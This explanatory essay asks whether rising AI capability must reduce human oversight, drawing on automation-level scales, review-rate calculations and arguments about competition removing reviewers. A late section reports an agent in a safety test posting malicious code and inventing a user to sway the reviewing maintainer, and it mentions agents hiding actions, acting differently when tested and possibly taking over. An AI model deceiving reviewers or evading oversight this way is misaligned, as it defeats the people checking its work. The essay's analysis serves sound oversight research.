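# Do more capable AI systems necessarily get less human oversight?

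## What autonomy, capability and oversight mean, and how they are graded

Human oversight of artificial intelligence is any arrangement in which people approve, watch, interrupt or later review what an AI system does. Existing machines give some reason to doubt the assumption, made in many forecasts, that people will check AI systems less and let them act alone for longer as the systems become more capable. A car's airbag inflates without anyone's approval. *Human-Centered Artificial Intelligence* (Shneiderman, 2020) lists it with pacemakers and anti-lock brakes among the devices that must act too fast for a person to intervene. An AI coding agent, a program built on a language model that can write software and run commands on a computer, is far more capable than an airbag, yet its user may have to approve every command before it runs.

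People oversee the airbag's design and the whole fleet of airbags in use, but not each inflation. Shneiderman argues that because a failure would be so serious, devices like this need very careful design, extensive testing and monitoring across large numbers of units in use.

*Capability* means how well a system can perform a task when allowed to try. *Autonomy* means how far a deployed system acts without a person's involvement. A laboratory can test capability before deployment, but autonomy depends on how the system is deployed. With the same underlying model, a coding agent has little autonomy under *per-action approval*, where a person must accept each step before the agent takes it, and much more under *auto-approve*, where steps go ahead without anyone accepting them. The *coupling* claim is that autonomy rises, and oversight falls, as capability rises.

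### Ten levels and four stages

Engineers graded autonomy long before language models existed. *Human and Computer Control of Undersea Teleoperators* (Sheridan and Verplank, 1978) reviewed how people and computers could share control of undersea vehicles and their mechanical arms and sensors during search and recovery work. Its ten-step scale became the standard reference for the *level of automation*, a grade for who decides and who acts. The table condenses the wording commonly used since 2000.

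| Level | What the computer does | What remains for the person |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | Gives no help | Every decision and action |
| 2 | Offers a complete set of options | Choosing and acting |
| 3 | Narrows the options to a few | Choosing and acting |
| 4 | Suggests one option | Accepting or rejecting it, and acting |
| 5 | Carries out its suggestion after approval | Approving each action |
| 6 | Acts after a fixed delay unless stopped | A veto within the time limit |
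| 7 | Acts, then always reports | Review afterwards |
| 8 | Acts, and reports if asked | Asking, then review |
| 9 | Acts, and reports if its program so determines | Review of whatever it reports |
| 10 | Decides and acts without regard to the person | Nothing |

A coding agent that needs approval for each action is at level 5. With auto-approve on, the same agent is at level 7 if it always lists what it has done, or level 8 if the user has to open a log to find out. The airbag belongs near the top, although its task is very simple. The scale therefore measures how authority is divided between person and machine, not how hard the task is or how well the machine does it.

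The scale is still biased, because each step from level 5 upwards reduces the person's role, so more automation can only appear as less human control. Shneiderman objects to one-dimensional scales for this reason, since designers can sometimes increase automation and human control together. He also quotes Sheridan's own remark from 2000 that people had taken the level descriptions "more seriously than were expected".

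A single number also does not show which part of a task the machine performs. *A model for types and levels of human interaction with automation* (Parasuraman, Sheridan and Wickens, 2000) divides tasks into four stages: acquiring information, analysing it, selecting a decision or action, and carrying it out. Designers can automate each stage to a different extent, from not at all to fully.

Air traffic controllers, for example, have to keep aircraft a safe distance apart. The 2003 human factors design standard from the FAA, the United States aviation regulator, describes a system that helps them do this.

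- Acquiring information: primary radar picks up echoes from the aircraft themselves, and secondary radar collects replies from their transponders.
- Analysing it: an algorithm combines the two and predicts that a pair of aircraft will come too close to each other.
- Selecting an action: the FAA's example stops at the prediction, but a more ambitious system could list the turns and climbs that would separate the pair, or recommend one of them.
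- Carrying it out: the controller could read the instruction to the pilot over the radio, or the system could transmit it to the cockpit directly.

A control centre might fully automate the radar and the prediction but leave the choice and the instruction to people, so only half the task would be highly automated. Researchers rank systems by *degree of automation*, which rises with both the level of automation and how late in the task the machine takes over. By this measure, a system that transmits instructions to pilots ranks above one that only predicts conflicts, even if both do their own part without help.

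The stage at which a machine goes wrong also affects what a person must check. Faulty radar data and a faulty algorithm can both produce a false prediction, and the FAA wants users to be able to tell which of the two has failed. Controllers, who used to estimate flight paths themselves, now have to judge a machine's estimates. Parasuraman and colleagues note more generally that automation changes people's work as well as replacing some of it, and that it can create new demands for coordination. In their model, designers choose a level of automation by looking first at its effects on human performance. The automation's reliability is a secondary criterion, as are the consequences of a wrong decision or action, so the machine's ability does not determine the level by itself.

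### The driving levels

The scale the public knows best is for cars. It comes from SAE International, a professional association for vehicle and aerospace engineers, whose *Taxonomy and Definitions for Terms Related to Driving Automation Systems* (2026) is the current edition of a document engineers usually call J3016. The previous edition (2021) sets out in detail what the person and the system each do at every level.

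The *operational design domain* is the set of conditions in which a system is meant to work, such as certain roads, speeds, weather or hours of the day. The *fallback* is whoever takes over when the system fails or reaches the limits of that domain. Taking over can mean driving on or bringing the car to a low-risk stop, for instance on the hard shoulder with its hazard lights on. The table combines the short descriptions from 2026 with the roles in the 2021 edition.

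| Level | What the system does | Who watches the road | Who is the fallback | Conditions |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | No sustained driving; at most warnings or momentary emergency help | Driver | Driver | Not applicable |
| 1 | Supports steering or speed | Driver | Driver | Limited |
| 2 | Supports steering and speed together | Driver | Driver | Limited |
| 3 | All of the driving | System | A person, after an alert or an evident malfunction | Limited |
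| 4 | All of the driving | System | System | Limited |
| 5 | All of the driving | System | System | All those in which people can drive |

At Level 3, the system takes over monitoring from the person, who may stop supervising the car but must be ready to take the wheel. At Level 4, the system also takes over the fallback, so a person in the car is a passenger and may fall asleep. At Level 5, the system is no longer limited to certain conditions.

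Up to Level 3, the system must disengage immediately when the user asks, but at Levels 4 and 5 it may delay, for example until it has brought the car to a low-risk stop. The 2021 edition still lists possible human roles at both of these higher levels, including dispatcher and remote assistant. In *remote assistance*, staff at a distance give advice to a driverless vehicle when it sends a request for help, usually without steering it.

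The levels describe a division of roles within stated conditions, not driving skill. The manufacturer assigns the level according to what it designed the system to do, and SAE International holds that no complete set of tests could establish a level from outside. It also says that the numbers do not rank systems by merit or technical sophistication, and that fractional levels such as 2.5 are meaningless.

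Driverless airport shuttles on enclosed, fixed tracks have met the description of Level 4 for decades, because barriers keep everything else out of their way. A Level 3 system that drives on open roads, in mixed traffic and bad weather, needs far more technical ability despite its lower level. *If Waymo cars are Level 4 automation* (Božović, 2026) puts Waymo's robotaxis at Level 4, the same level as the shuttles. The limits on where a system may operate need not reflect its ability. SAE International notes that a manufacturer may also set them for business reasons, such as expected revenue or its approach to risk.

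The levels describe the role that the design expects of a person, so they don't record actual supervision either. A prototype designed for Level 4 remains Level 4 even while a test driver sits behind the wheel and supervises constantly. The user of a Level 3 car who has improperly fallen asleep still counts as the fallback.

### Four versions of the coupling claim

People who say that more capable systems get less oversight may mean different things, and evidence for one version of the claim may have no bearing on the others.

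The *conceptual* version is that autonomy is part of what capability means. *Defining AI Agents* (Lassiter and Bent, 2026) comes close to this view. It surveys ways to evaluate agents along five dimensions, including autonomy, understood as the capacity to operate without external guidance, and it treats all five as capabilities that a benchmark might measure. It also quotes OpenAI's definition of agents as "systems that independently accomplish tasks on your behalf", which makes independence part of the word's meaning. If autonomy is a capability, then by definition a system gains autonomy as it gains capabilities.

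That conclusion is easy to reach, because it concerns only what a system could do unaided. SAE International's 2021 edition traces the ambiguity to the word "autonomous", which roboticists had long used for systems with both the ability and the authority to decide for themselves. Authority comes from whoever deploys the system, so an agent that works for eight hours without guidance in a laboratory test might then go to a customer who approves its every step. If autonomy is defined as what a deployed system does, the conceptual version of the claim fails, but this follows from the choice of definition, and no experiment could settle the matter. If autonomy is instead defined as ability, how much authority such systems receive remains a separate question.

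A more substantial claim, the *technical* version, is that people can safely leave a system alone only where it is reliable enough. Reliability is then necessary for safe autonomy, but it doesn't follow that a reliable system will be given autonomy. Whether a system is reliable enough also depends on where it operates. The airport shuttle is reliable enough on its own track but would not be at an ordinary junction.

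A capable agent can also be unreliable over a long job. If an agent performs each step correctly 99% of the time, and its errors are independent of one another, it will finish a 100-step job without an error only about 37% of the time (0.99¹⁰⁰). It may therefore be a poor candidate for a day's unsupervised work even if it does well on individual steps.

In the *behavioural* version of the claim, people and organisations in practice oversee AI systems less as those systems become more capable. This could happen in two ways. Someone may decide to loosen the controls, as when a user turns on auto-approve after a month without trouble. Or the controls may stay the same while the person using them checks less because they have come to expect the system to work, which researchers call *automation complacency*. The FAA's standard warns that higher trust in automation is not always better, since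 users may overlook its errors. Only observation can establish how often either happens, through records of systems in use and experiments on how people monitor machines.

Finally, the *normative* version says that oversight should fall as systems improve. Supporters can argue that human checking takes time, and that a reviewer who is less accurate than the machine may make its work worse. Opponents can reply that people give better systems larger tasks, in which a rare mistake does more damage. The FAA's standard generally favours human involvement. It requires designers to keep the user in command, because the user bears the final responsibility and automation can fail, and to give the user an active role at every level of automation. It allows automation to block a user's action without an override only in cases like the airbag's, where the user would have no time to decide.

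Each of these versions can be true or false independently of the others. The technical version could be true and the behavioural one false if cautious institutions kept close watch over systems that no longer needed it. The result would be a *deployment overhang*, a gap between the autonomy a system could handle and the autonomy it is given. If people stopped checking systems they should have kept checking, the behavioural version could be true and the normative one false. A single well-documented type of system that became more capable under steady or growing oversight would refute the claim that more capable systems necessarily get less oversight, but it would not rule out a general tendency.

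### Measuring oversight

Whether oversight has fallen also depends on what one counts. The *review rate* is the share of a system's actions or outputs that a person checks. Interruptions are the times a person stops the system partway through a task. Review afterwards includes reading logs, testing finished work and investigating failures. Total hours of human review are the working time people spend on all of this.

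Interruptions are the hardest of these measures to interpret. Fewer interruptions may mean that the system makes fewer mistakes, or that nobody is watching. Interruptions can also increase when a user stops approving each step and only watches, because the user can no longer refuse a bad step before it starts and has to interrupt the agent instead.

Reviewing a system's actions afterwards is most useful when people can still undo the damage. Shneiderman gives the example of flash crashes, in which high-frequency trading programs have caused billions of dollars in losses within minutes. No one could have approved each trade, but market managers can often repair the harm if they have adequate logs. Logs help much less when the harm can't be undone, as when a faulty airbag injures someone.

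The number of actions people check can rise while the share they check falls. Suppose an agent takes 100 actions a day and a person checks them all. The agent improves, its owners give it more work, and it now takes 1,000 actions a day, of which people check 200, or 20%.

| Measure | Before | After |
|---|---|---|
| Actions per day | 100 | 1,000 |
| Review rate | 100% | 20% |
| Reviews per day | 100 | 200 |
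| Review time, at one minute each | 1 h 40 min | 3 h 20 min |
| Actions that no person checks | 0 | 800 |

The review rate has fallen to a fifth of what it was, while the number of reviews has doubled. A critic could correctly report that people now check only one action in five, and the company could correctly reply that it spends twice as much time on oversight as before. If the reviewers then halved their time on each action to 30 seconds, the total would return to the original 1 hour 40 minutes, spread over twice as many reviews.

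What matters for safety is how many errors get through, and for that one needs the *catch rate*, the share of a system's errors that a reviewer detects and stops. If N is the number of actions, e the share of them that contain an error and c the catch rate, then

errors that get through = N × e × (1 − c).

Suppose 2% of the agent's actions contain an error and reviewers stop 80% of the errors in the actions they check. When the agent takes 100 actions a day and reviewers check them all, the catch rate is 80% and 100 × 0.02 × 0.2 = 0.4 errors a day get through. When it takes 1,000 and they check a random fifth, the catch rate drops to 16%, although the reviewers are as attentive as before, and 1,000 × 0.02 × 0.84 = 16.8 errors a day get through. To bring that back to 0.4, the agent's error rate would have to fall 42-fold, from 2% to just under 0.05%.

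Random picking is the pessimistic case for a competent reviewer. If people could tell in advance which 200 actions were risky, and those included all the errors, the catch rate would stay at 80% and 4 errors a day would get through. An *automated reviewer*, a second model or program that allows or blocks an agent's actions in place of a person, may do some of the sorting. If it checked the remaining 800 actions, every action would be checked, but the human review rate would still be 20%.

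## The view that competition removes the human as systems improve

In 2012 Holden Karnofsky, a co-founder of the charity evaluator GiveWell, published a critique of the Singularity Institute, an organisation that studied the dangers of advanced AI. One of his objections was that the institute had neglected the difference between an AI that works as a *tool*, giving people advice, and one that works as an *agent*, taking actions itself. His example of a tool was Google Maps. *Holden Karnofsky's Singularity Institute Objection 2* reproduces the passage in which he calls it "far more intelligent than I am when it comes to planning routes". The program scores possible routes and displays the best one, but the driver decides whether to follow it. It would be at about level 4 on Sheridan and Verplank's ten-step scale, and would stay at that level even if its routes improved.

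Another post, *Tools versus agents*, quotes Karnofsky's definitions of a tool and an agent. Both first calculate which action would maximise some quantity, given the available data. The tool then summarises the calculation for its user, including the action's likely effects and the alternatives to it, while the agent carries the action out. The post gives the example of an AI that is asked to prevent human suffering and comes up with two plans, one to kill everyone and the other to cure all diseases and make everyone young and immortal. A tool would show a person both plans before anything happened, whereas an agent would execute whichever plan scored higher.

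Karnofsky believed that programmers could separate calculation from action in most or all modern software. He wrote that an artificial general intelligence in "tool mode" could be "extraordinarily useful but far more safe" than one that acted on its own. If he was right, AI systems could become much more capable while people still approved every action.

### The rising price of a reviewer

*Why Tool AIs Want to Be Agent AIs*, by the independent researcher Gwern Branwen, is the best-known reply. It quotes Karnofsky at length and argues that tools will lose out to agents. Gwern points out that people care less about getting good directions than about arriving without having to drive. A person who must approve or carry out each step also takes time, and that delay matters more as the rest of the process gets faster.

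Amdahl's law, a rule from computer engineering, makes this exact. If one step takes up a share *p* of the total time, and someone makes that step *s* times faster, the whole process becomes faster by a factor of

1 / ((1 − p) + p/s).

Removing the step gives a speed-up of 1 / (1 − p). Suppose an agent needs 60 minutes for a task and a person then spends 10 minutes reviewing the result. The review takes a seventh of the total time (p = 1/7), so a firm that drops it finishes each task 1.17 times as fast. The table shows the speed-up from dropping the review when the agent becomes ten times faster, and then ten times faster again, while the review still takes 10 minutes.

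| Agent's time | Reviewer's time | Total time | Reviewer's share | Speed-up from removing the reviewer |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 60 min | 10 min | 70 min | 14% | 1.17 |
| 6 min | 10 min | 16 min | 63% | 2.67 |
| 36 s | 10 min | 10 min 36 s | 94% | 17.7 |

The reviewer is no slower than before, but a firm that keeps the review now gives up far more speed. The first tenfold improvement in the agent makes the whole process only 4.4 times as fast, and an agent that worked instantly would make it only seven times as fast. A firm that buys a better model gets the full benefit only if it also shortens or drops the review.

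Gwern applies the law to high-frequency trading. If a person accounts for half the delay in each decision, the trading program can never run more than twice as fast as it does now, which Gwern calls a "crippling disadvantage" against rivals with no person in the loop. Gwern uses this to explain what happened at Knight Capital, a trading firm that lost about $440 million in 2012 when faulty software sent out unintended orders for about 45 minutes. On this account, no profitable firm in that business could keep many people in the loop, so when something went wrong it was hard for anyone to work out the problem and step in before the losses grew.

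Trading is an extreme case because the delay itself loses money. In much other work, an agent can start its next task while a person reviews the last one, so the number of reviewers matters more than the delay. If each review takes ten minutes, an agent that spends 60 minutes on a task occupies one reviewer for a sixth of the time. An agent that spends six minutes on a task creates 100 minutes of reviewing every hour and needs nearly two reviewers. Review again takes more time relative to the agent's work, but the firm can hire more reviewers, whereas hiring would not remove the delay for a high-frequency trader.

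The calculation also assumes that reviewing never gets quicker. If better software cut the review of a six-minute task from ten minutes to one, dropping the review would again give a speed-up of only 1.17. The pressure to drop review comes specifically from the agent's speed, so an agent that made fewer mistakes but took just as long would leave every figure in the table unchanged. The table also omits the errors that reviewers catch, which a firm would have to weigh against the time saved.

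Gwern similarly argues that people who seldom need to correct a machine lose the skill to do so, and may eventually introduce more mistakes than they remove. Gwern also expects automation complacency to lead people to act on a system's advice without checking it, even though the software hasn't changed and the summary they read may omit the drawback that would have mattered most to them. For example, many drivers follow Google Maps' directions and change the traffic by doing so. A driver who accepts every route nominally reviews 100% of them, but may catch almost none of the errors.

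### How large the incentive might be

*Quantifying AI's Economic Potential* (Sytsma, 2025), a report for the research organisation RAND, compares the economic effects of AI tools and AI agents by modelling two extreme economies from 2025 to 2045. In "Tool World", AI only makes human workers and researchers more productive. In "Agent World", AI can replace them, and people can run as many copies of it as their computing power allows. Across many simulations with varying assumptions, Agent World's economy grew faster than Tool World's by an average of 3.8 percentage points a year, with a median of 2.6, and ended up three to four times as large.

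A few very fast-growing simulations account for much of that final gap. A steady lead of 3.8 percentage points a year would only about double Agent World's size relative to Tool World's over 20 years, but in some runs Agent World finished several orders of magnitude ahead. In about 2% of the simulations, Tool World grew faster because the agents were inefficient and short of computing power.

Sytsma acknowledges how much the result depends on the model's assumptions. Human population growth limits Tool World but not Agent World, so a large difference was to be expected. The model also assumes that researchers have solved the problems of making agents safe. Under these assumptions, giving up agents until 2045 would make sense only if the benefits outside the model, such as safety and stability, were worth between 1.2 and 2.8 times a year's GDP, depending on attitudes to risk.

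These figures are an upper bound on what agents could be worth to a whole economy. They are weak evidence of what a single firm would gain by dropping its human reviewers, because the model compares an economy where AI assists workers with one where AI fully replaces them. It has no case in between, where agents do the work and people check part of it.

### What can hold the pressure back

Gwern accepts that, despite competition, several things "may slow or stop the adoption of Agent AIs": unusual situations, legal regulation, fear of very bad outcomes, and worry about failures that hit many systems at once, as when someone hacks a fleet of drones. But Gwern adds that "the pressure will always be there".

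Regulation can weaken the competitive pressure to remove human reviewers. A firm loses business by keeping a reviewer only if its rivals can operate without one, so a rule that requires every firm in the market to keep one removes the disadvantage, at least within the regulator's jurisdiction. Liability can also weaken the pressure, because a company that must pay for the damage its AI agents do has to weigh that cost against the time it saves by removing reviewers.

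Fear of rare disasters is a weaker restraint. A firm that drops its checks may go for years without an accident while undercutting more careful rivals. It also has less reason to guard against a disaster that would cost more than the firm is worth, because other people would bear part of the loss.

The economic argument therefore supports the behavioural version of the coupling claim, as a tendency. Faster systems make an unchanged human check more expensive, and some organisations will respond by checking less. Whether most do depends on how strong the opposing forces are, which the argument does not settle. The argument does not support the normative version, because a firm can profit from removing a check that its customers or the public needed.

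### Does acting make a system more intelligent?

Gwern gives more weight to a different argument, that a system free to act will also become better at thinking. The argument begins with a short proof that an agent with enough data to learn when not to act should do at least as well as a tool everywhere, and better wherever actions help. This is because an agent can always behave like a tool by only communicating.

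Acting helps with learning because a program that can choose its own examples needs fewer of them. Suppose a program has to find a threshold between 0 and 1, and each example shows only whether one number is above or below it. With randomly chosen numbers, the program needs on the order of 1/ε examples to locate the threshold to within ε. If it always tests the midpoint of the remaining range, it halves that range each time and needs only about log₂(1/ε). For an accuracy of 0.001, that means about ten examples instead of roughly a thousand.

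Gwern also gives examples from machine learning. AlphaGo, DeepMind's Go program, first learned to predict human players' moves. It then played against itself, which took it from professional to superhuman strength and let it explore positions that never occurred in the human games. The difference is starker with a robot arm, because a collection of random arm movements would probably contain no successful grip, and a program that only studied the collection would have nothing to learn from. The program can make progress if it can try a movement, see how close it came and try again. Gwern extends the idea to choices inside the computation, such as which parts of an image to examine closely, how long to keep calculating and how to design the network.

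Most of these actions take place inside a computer while engineers are building the system. A model that chose its own training examples can still wait for a person's approval after deployment, so the argument supports freedom to act during training much more than it supports less oversight in use. This difference shrinks when a system has to learn from the real world, because a person who approved every trial would slow its learning as well as its work.

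The computer scientist Boaz Barak disputes even the part about training. He expects tools and agents to specialise, though he accepts that agents are useful and that people will build them, and he does not argue that humans must always stay in the loop. He thinks the most efficient way to turn computing power into intelligence is to train a very large model to make predictions from fixed data. Developers can then add the ability to act. He described GPT-3.5, an early model behind ChatGPT, as an "intelligence forklift" that had taken 99.9% of the computation, plus a light adapter that turned it into a useful chatbot.

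If Barak is right, high capability does not require a system that acts for itself. But his account is less reassuring about deployment. If the adapter is a small addition to an expensive model, anyone who has the model can cheaply turn it from an adviser into an agent, and whether it remains a tool depends on the people who control it. Gwern also reports having considered agent-like planning inside a tool a mostly theoretical possibility until GPT-3, trained only to predict text, proved good at imitating agents.

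Commercial incentives have since drawn developers towards agents. *Aren't AIs just tools?*, part of the online material for a 2025 book by Eliezer Yudkowsky and Nate Soares, says that AI companies are building agents because "it makes business sense", since users want them and investors are excited about them. It also argues that engineers cannot keep a model docile just by wanting it to be, because training a system to be more effective tends to make it behave more like an agent, and longer tasks require more initiative. A company could still make such a system ask for approval before each step.

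### Advanced chess

Gwern's most detailed historical case is advanced chess, in which players may consult a chess program during the game. Garry Kasparov, who had lost a match to the computer Deep Blue in 1997, helped launch it with a match against Veselin Topalov in 1998. By Gwern's account, grandmasters at first chose most of the moves and used the program to catch blunders. Through the late 1990s and early 2000s, players handed over most of the play but still added a great deal by choosing among the moves that several programs suggested. From around 2007, players increasingly won because their human opponents made mistakes, some as trivial as clicking on the wrong square. By then, people contributed mainly by preparing the openings.

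Other evidence supports the middle stage of this account, in which people still improve on what computers do alone. In 2005 two American amateurs, Steven Cramton and Zackary Stephen, won an online chess tournament open to any combination of people and computers, against teams that included grandmasters. Kasparov, writing in the *New York Review of Books* in 2010, attributed their win to their skill in directing their programs.

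The date of the last change is less certain. Tyler Cowen's *Average Is Over* (2013), an economist's account published several years after Gwern's turning point, still presented teams of people and programs as stronger than programs alone. In both accounts, a person could for a time improve the play of a machine that was already better than any person. Deep Blue had beaten the world champion eight years before the amateurs won their tournament. A weaker reviewer can evidently be useful as long as it and the machine make different mistakes.

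Chess also has almost ideal conditions for competition to remove people. Every game has a clear result, a bad move injures nobody, and the rules of these open tournaments did not require a human to approve the moves. Organisers of ordinary tournaments ban chess programs during play, so people still choose every move there, although a program on a phone could beat them all. The programs improved equally in both settings, and the rules determined how much of the game people handed over.

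### Forecasts that build in falling oversight

Several well-known accounts of AI risk depend on the idea that people will hand over control as systems improve, but they give different reasons for it. Dan Hendrycks, in *Natural Selection Favors AIs over Humans* (2023), argues by analogy with evolution. He expects companies and armed forces to keep the AI systems that serve them best in competition and discard the others, and he expects the surviving systems to take over human roles and act with little supervision. The same mechanism would favour supervised systems if customers, insurers or regulators rejected unsupervised ones. Hendrycks does not treat the outcome as fixed, since he proposes constraints on what AI agents may do and institutions that encourage cooperation.

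*Gradual Disempowerment* (Kulveit and colleagues, 2025) also argues that human control weakens as AI becomes more capable. Economies, states and cultures serve people's interests today partly because they need people to work, pay taxes, fight and take part. As AI becomes a cheaper or better substitute, organisations that keep relying on people fall behind, and each replacement weakens people's influence over society. This can happen without any AI system rebelling. The argument is about this broader influence more than oversight of particular AI systems, and a company could review its AI agents carefully while its workers lost their bargaining power.

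In *AI 2027*, a scenario that Daniel Kokotajlo and colleagues published in 2025, human oversight declines as an AI company uses its own systems to speed up its research. Eventually its staff can barely follow the work, and older models do much of the monitoring of newer ones. Rivalry with China discourages slowing down. The scenario assumes that competition will reduce oversight and explores what would follow. But it has two endings, which depend on whether people press on or slow down and return to systems they can understand.

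Kokotajlo's more recent disagreements have been about timing. In the podcast episode *AI researchers debate what we should do next* (Patel, 2026), he put the chance that a rapid intelligence explosion would lead to AI more competent than any human expert before 2029 at above 50%, while the researcher Ege Erdil put it at around 20%. These estimates help predict when the pressure on human reviewers might become intense, but not how institutions would respond to it.

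At the Hinton Lectures in Toronto in November 2026, Geoffrey Hinton, whose work helped to found modern AI, compared people supervising a much more intelligent system to a five-year-old supervising "an extremely tough adult", and remarked that nature offers few examples of the less intelligent controlling the more intelligent (Field, 2026, *'Sock puppets'*). His analogy bears on the technical version of the claim rather than the economic one, since it concerns whether people could supervise such a system at all. But checking an answer can be far easier than finding it, as Gwern, following the philosopher Nick Bostrom, notes of some mathematical problems. Anyone can multiply two numbers to confirm that they are the factors of a third, however hard they were to find. The analogy is strongest where answers are hard to check, or where the system is trying to deceive the person checking it.

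Paul Christiano helped invent the technique of training models on people's ratings of their answers, and he joined OpenAI's board in September 2026. Deception is central to his warnings. He opened his lectures in Toronto by saying that there was "a high risk of an AI takeover within the next three years". According to *Driverless* (Wells, 2026), he meant that AI systems pursuing their own goals would make the decisions people make today, and that anyone who tried to stop them would be as ineffective as a private citizen trying to stop the US military. He put the odds over three years at "something like a coin flip" if development continued as fast as possible.

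In September, Christiano (2026) put the overall risk at 4% over one year and 15% over three in his *Personal statement on joining the OpenAI board*, but warned that the numbers did not come from a precise model. By November, in the podcast episode *Paul Christiano* (Patel, 2026), he thought the risk over the next year was closer to 10% than to 1%, and significantly higher if developers pressed ahead without precautions that slowed them down.

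He argues for the loss of control in two steps, neither of which depends on firms dropping human reviewers to save time. First, AI systems may soon automate AI research, so that each generation speeds up work on the next and capabilities rise very quickly. Second, developers train agents to collect as much reward as they can, which may lead the agents to undermine human control and hide what they have done. Field reports his main example, a test by the UK AI Security Institute in which an agent built on Anthropic's Claude posted malicious code to a real software project, then invented a user to help persuade the human maintainer reviewing the code to accept it. Christiano warned in another lecture that systems can also recognise when someone is testing them and change their behaviour, so good conduct in an evaluation may not carry over to deployment.

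In Christiano's account, competition is the reason developers may fail to stop. Gibbs (2026), in *Expert warns AI could create confusion to undermine governments*, quotes him on the attitude "if I don't do this, someone else will", which he fears could produce a race to the bottom. Holding back a dangerous system may not be enough either. He told Patel that security at the leading companies is too weak, so a system they delayed for safety reasons could leak or be stolen by a rival. He concludes that developers should slow down now, which Gibbs reports as "not training GPT-7", until they have the means to slow down later.

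The blogger Zvi Mowshowitz (2026) goes further in *Being Against Handoverism*. He writes that if companies build superintelligent systems, the alternatives to letting those systems take charge all seem to him either worse or too unstable to last, though he would welcome a better plan. The exception he allows is not building superintelligent AI. On that view, people could keep control only by limiting capability, and competition would matter most when companies decide whether to build the next system, before there is anything to oversee.

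## The view that autonomy is a choice made by designers and institutions

Developers can keep people in charge of a capable AI system by restricting what it does without asking, rather than by limiting its capability. Feng, McDonald and Zhang (2025) argue in *Levels of Autonomy for AI Agents* that an agent's autonomy is a design decision that developers can make separately from decisions about its capability and the environment it works in. Their scale has five levels, each named after the user's role, and autonomy rises as the user's involvement falls.

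| Level | User's role | What the agent does | What control the user has |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | Operator | Helps when called on, and may suggest actions | Makes the plan; starts or approves each action |
| 2 | Collaborator | Shares the planning and the work | Can edit the agent's work or take it over at any point |
| 3 | Consultant | Plans and does most of the work, and asks for advice | Gives detailed feedback and requests changes |
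| 4 | Approver | Works alone until it is stuck or reaches a consequential action | Approves those actions, and can set in advance which ones need approval |
| 5 | Observer | Plans and does everything | Reads activity logs; has an emergency off switch |

The name of Level 4, "approver", can mislead because a person in that role decides on only a few of the agent's actions. Requiring approval for every action is closest to Level 1.

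### One request at five levels

Feng and colleagues illustrate the scale with one imagined agent. It can operate a computer's windows and menus, browse the web, run code and write documents. Its user asks for help understanding how generative AI has affected the United States economy since ChatGPT's release in 2022. The model, tools and request stay the same at every level.

At Level 1, the user plans the research. The agent suggests queries when the user opens a search engine, summarises reports on request, and offers to complete lines of code. At Level 2, the agent drafts a plan, which the user edits directly. The user assigns the reading to the agent and does the data analysis. If the agent starts inventing references, the user can take over the reading.

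At Level 3, the user can comment on the plan but may have no way to edit it or take over. In the example, the user wants to see the research questions before any data analysis, so the agent rewrites its plan. The agent also asks which areas of the literature deserve a closer look. At Level 4, the agent shows its plan without inviting comments. It stops only when it needs a password and when it needs the user to confirm a format it has already picked for the report. At Level 5, the agent turns the original request into a finished report and works around any obstacle by itself. A user who dislikes its direction can only shut it down.

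This is enough to refute the claim that an agent's capability determines its autonomy. But Feng and colleagues only sketched the five versions and did not build them to compare the results. The example shows what designers could do with a capable agent, but it is not evidence of what they usually do.

The paper also sorts existing products and research systems into levels of autonomy. It puts OpenAI's Operator, a web-browsing agent released in 2025, at Level 2, and Voyager, a 2023 research agent that plays Minecraft, at Level 5. The older system has more autonomy because its mistakes stay inside a game, whereas Operator acts on real websites.

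Feng and colleagues also separate autonomy from *agency*, the capacity to form an intention and carry it out. An agent whose only tool is a calculator has little agency, but it has a great deal of autonomy if it runs unsupervised in the background all day. An agent with many tools that keeps asking for its user's views has more agency and less autonomy. Developers can therefore limit an agent in two ways, by removing tools or by requiring it to consult someone. Removing tools limits the agent even if the person it should consult is not paying attention.

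However, the scale does not measure human oversight directly, because its "user" is whoever makes the initial request, and that may be another AI system. A company could build a network of Level 1 agents, each waiting for another agent's instructions, in which no person approved anything. Every agent would have low autonomy on this scale, even though the network would have almost no human oversight.

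A lower autonomy level does not guarantee lower risk either. Feng and colleagues compare a Level 5 agent that can earn money on its own with a Level 4 agent that needs one simple approval to do the same. The Level 4 agent would appear safer in a safety test with no user present, although any user could give the approval with one click.

### Human control on a separate axis

On Feng and colleagues' scale, more autonomy still means less for the user to do. Shneiderman questions that trade-off by putting automation and human control on separate axes. The table lists his examples for each combination and four designs for a device that gives hospital patients pain relief.

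| | Low automation | High automation |
|---|---|---|
| High human control | Bicycles and pianos. The patient squeezes a trigger for each dose, within fixed limits. | Lifts and phone cameras. The patient squeezes a trigger, and the device works out a suitable dose. |
| Low human control | Clocks, mousetraps and land mines. A drip delivers a fixed amount. | Airbags and pacemakers. The device chooses doses from sensor readings and the time of day. |

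Neither the drip nor the fully automatic device can measure how much pain the patient feels. The trigger solves that problem but creates a risk of overdose, so the device blocks further doses, typically for 6 to 10 minutes, and caps the total over one to four hours. In Shneiderman's preferred design, the patient still asks for relief, but software sets the dose using data about the patient and the disease. Staff in a hospital control centre monitor hundreds of the devices and review their records.

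A hospital that replaced its drips with this design would increase both automation and human control. On a one-dimensional scale, the change would have to count as a move towards either human control or automation. Shneiderman criticises the driving levels for the same "unnecessary trade-off".

Human control in Shneiderman's sense can involve little oversight, though. A phone camera's user frames the picture, sees a preview and can tap the screen to change the focus, while the camera sets the aperture and corrects for shaking hands without anyone's approval. The user controls the result but checks few of the steps. The control centre for pain relief is a clearer case of oversight growing with automation, because it adds people whose job is to watch the machines. Shneiderman also acknowledges that researchers still need objective measures of control and autonomy, and without them it is hard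 to test whether a new design has increased both.

Shneiderman accepts that a design can run with more automation and less human supervision once it has proved itself, and that a computer can take over a task as the task's setting becomes standardised. Lifts stopped needing human operators because a lift shaft is predictable and engineers added several independent safety systems, not because lifts became good at a wide range of tasks. He expects complex and poorly understood tasks to need high human control as well as high automation.

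### Earlier objections from military and space robotics

Engineers working on military robots had reached similar conclusions years earlier. In *The Role of Autonomy in DoD Systems* (2012), a task force of the Defense Science Board, which advises the US Department of Defense, reviewed many studies of "levels of autonomy" that the department had funded. The board called the studies counter-productive and recommended abandoning the levels.

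The task force objected to Sheridan's levels partly because a machine can be at several levels at once. An unmanned aircraft might follow its route without help while an operator points its camera, and the division of work might change again for landing. The task force also objected that developers had turned the levels into a roadmap, treating each one as a harder milestone than the last. Developers concentrated on what the machine could do and neglected the displays and tools its operators needed. The armed forces then had to assign extra staff to fill the gaps, so adding autonomy sometimes increased the number of people a system required.

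The task force proposed replacing the levels with an approach in which designers decide separately who performs each function. They would do this for every phase of a mission and for everyone involved, from the vehicle's operator to the mission commander.

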